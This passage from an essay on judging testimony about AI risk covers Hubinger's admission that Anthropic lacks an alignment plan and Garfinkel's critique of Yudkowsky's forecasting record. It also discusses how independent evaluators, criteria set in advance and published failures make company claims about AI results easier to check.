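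Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, may have given better evidence than Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, so he is in a position to know whether there is a plan. Admitting that there isn't one reflects badly on Anthropic, though it probably did him little harm, because the company presents itself as the one that takes these dangers seriously. But he was describing something he can see for himself, while Coxon was making a forecast.

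### Judging a source by its record

Another way to weigh testimony is to look at the speaker's past mistakes. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, did this for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had recently written as if humanity were almost certain to die. Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this view because they trusted Yudkowsky, so they should know his record.

As a young man, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and he founded an organisation partly in response. Later he was very confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly, though the arguments for this still had large gaps. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that his estimates of the risk from AI deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

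Critics replied that anyone could make a similar list about any thinker who had taken risks. One AI researcher said a mixed record is unavoidable in a new field, and that judging people by their failures favours those who never make bold claims. He added that many people who once disagreed with Yudkowsky had since moved towards his view, and that the main reason to listen to a pioneer is to learn which ideas to take seriously, not which probabilities to use.

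Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought this was separate from whether his probabilities were reliable. Another researcher explained why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters only in one case in 10,000. If the risk is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

The best objection is that Garfinkel's examples may not be representative. He called them cherry-picked in the review, and later explained that they were the first ones that came to mind and that he should have been clearer about this. If one forecaster is wrong 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and each has made 50 predictions, a critic can find five failures for either, so five failures don't show which forecaster the critic is describing. The list also stops in 2022, before the Mathematical Olympiad result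 that favoured Yudkowsky over Paul Christiano.

The nanotechnology example is still useful because it was so similar to the present claim. Someone who was once very sure that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and was wrong, has shown that he can be overconfident. That's a reason to give his confidence less weight, but not to ignore his arguments, which other people can examine without trusting him.

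### Depending less on the speaker

Outside evaluation helps most when the evaluator runs the test and decides what to publish. ARC Prize did both, so anyone can see the 62.7% beside the 99.9%. METR had less freedom at Anthropic, which kept most of the key evidence private. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to come back may also hesitate to criticise it. Even with these limits, outside evaluation is better than a company rating its own research with its own models.

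Criteria set in advance make it harder to redefine success afterwards. When ARC Prize launched its test, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard for Astra. Anthropic could do the same for "autonomous" by publishing, before its next search, the instructions it will give Claude and the decisions it will leave to scientists.

Publishing failures shows readers how many attempts were made. If a company runs 20 searches and announces only the one that seems to have worked, readers will think it succeeded the first time. Anthropic has admitted that Claude sometimes proposed useless ideas during the work on vaults. A count of those ideas would be more informative, as would a report of what happened to the other enzymes among the 20 its agents picked out.
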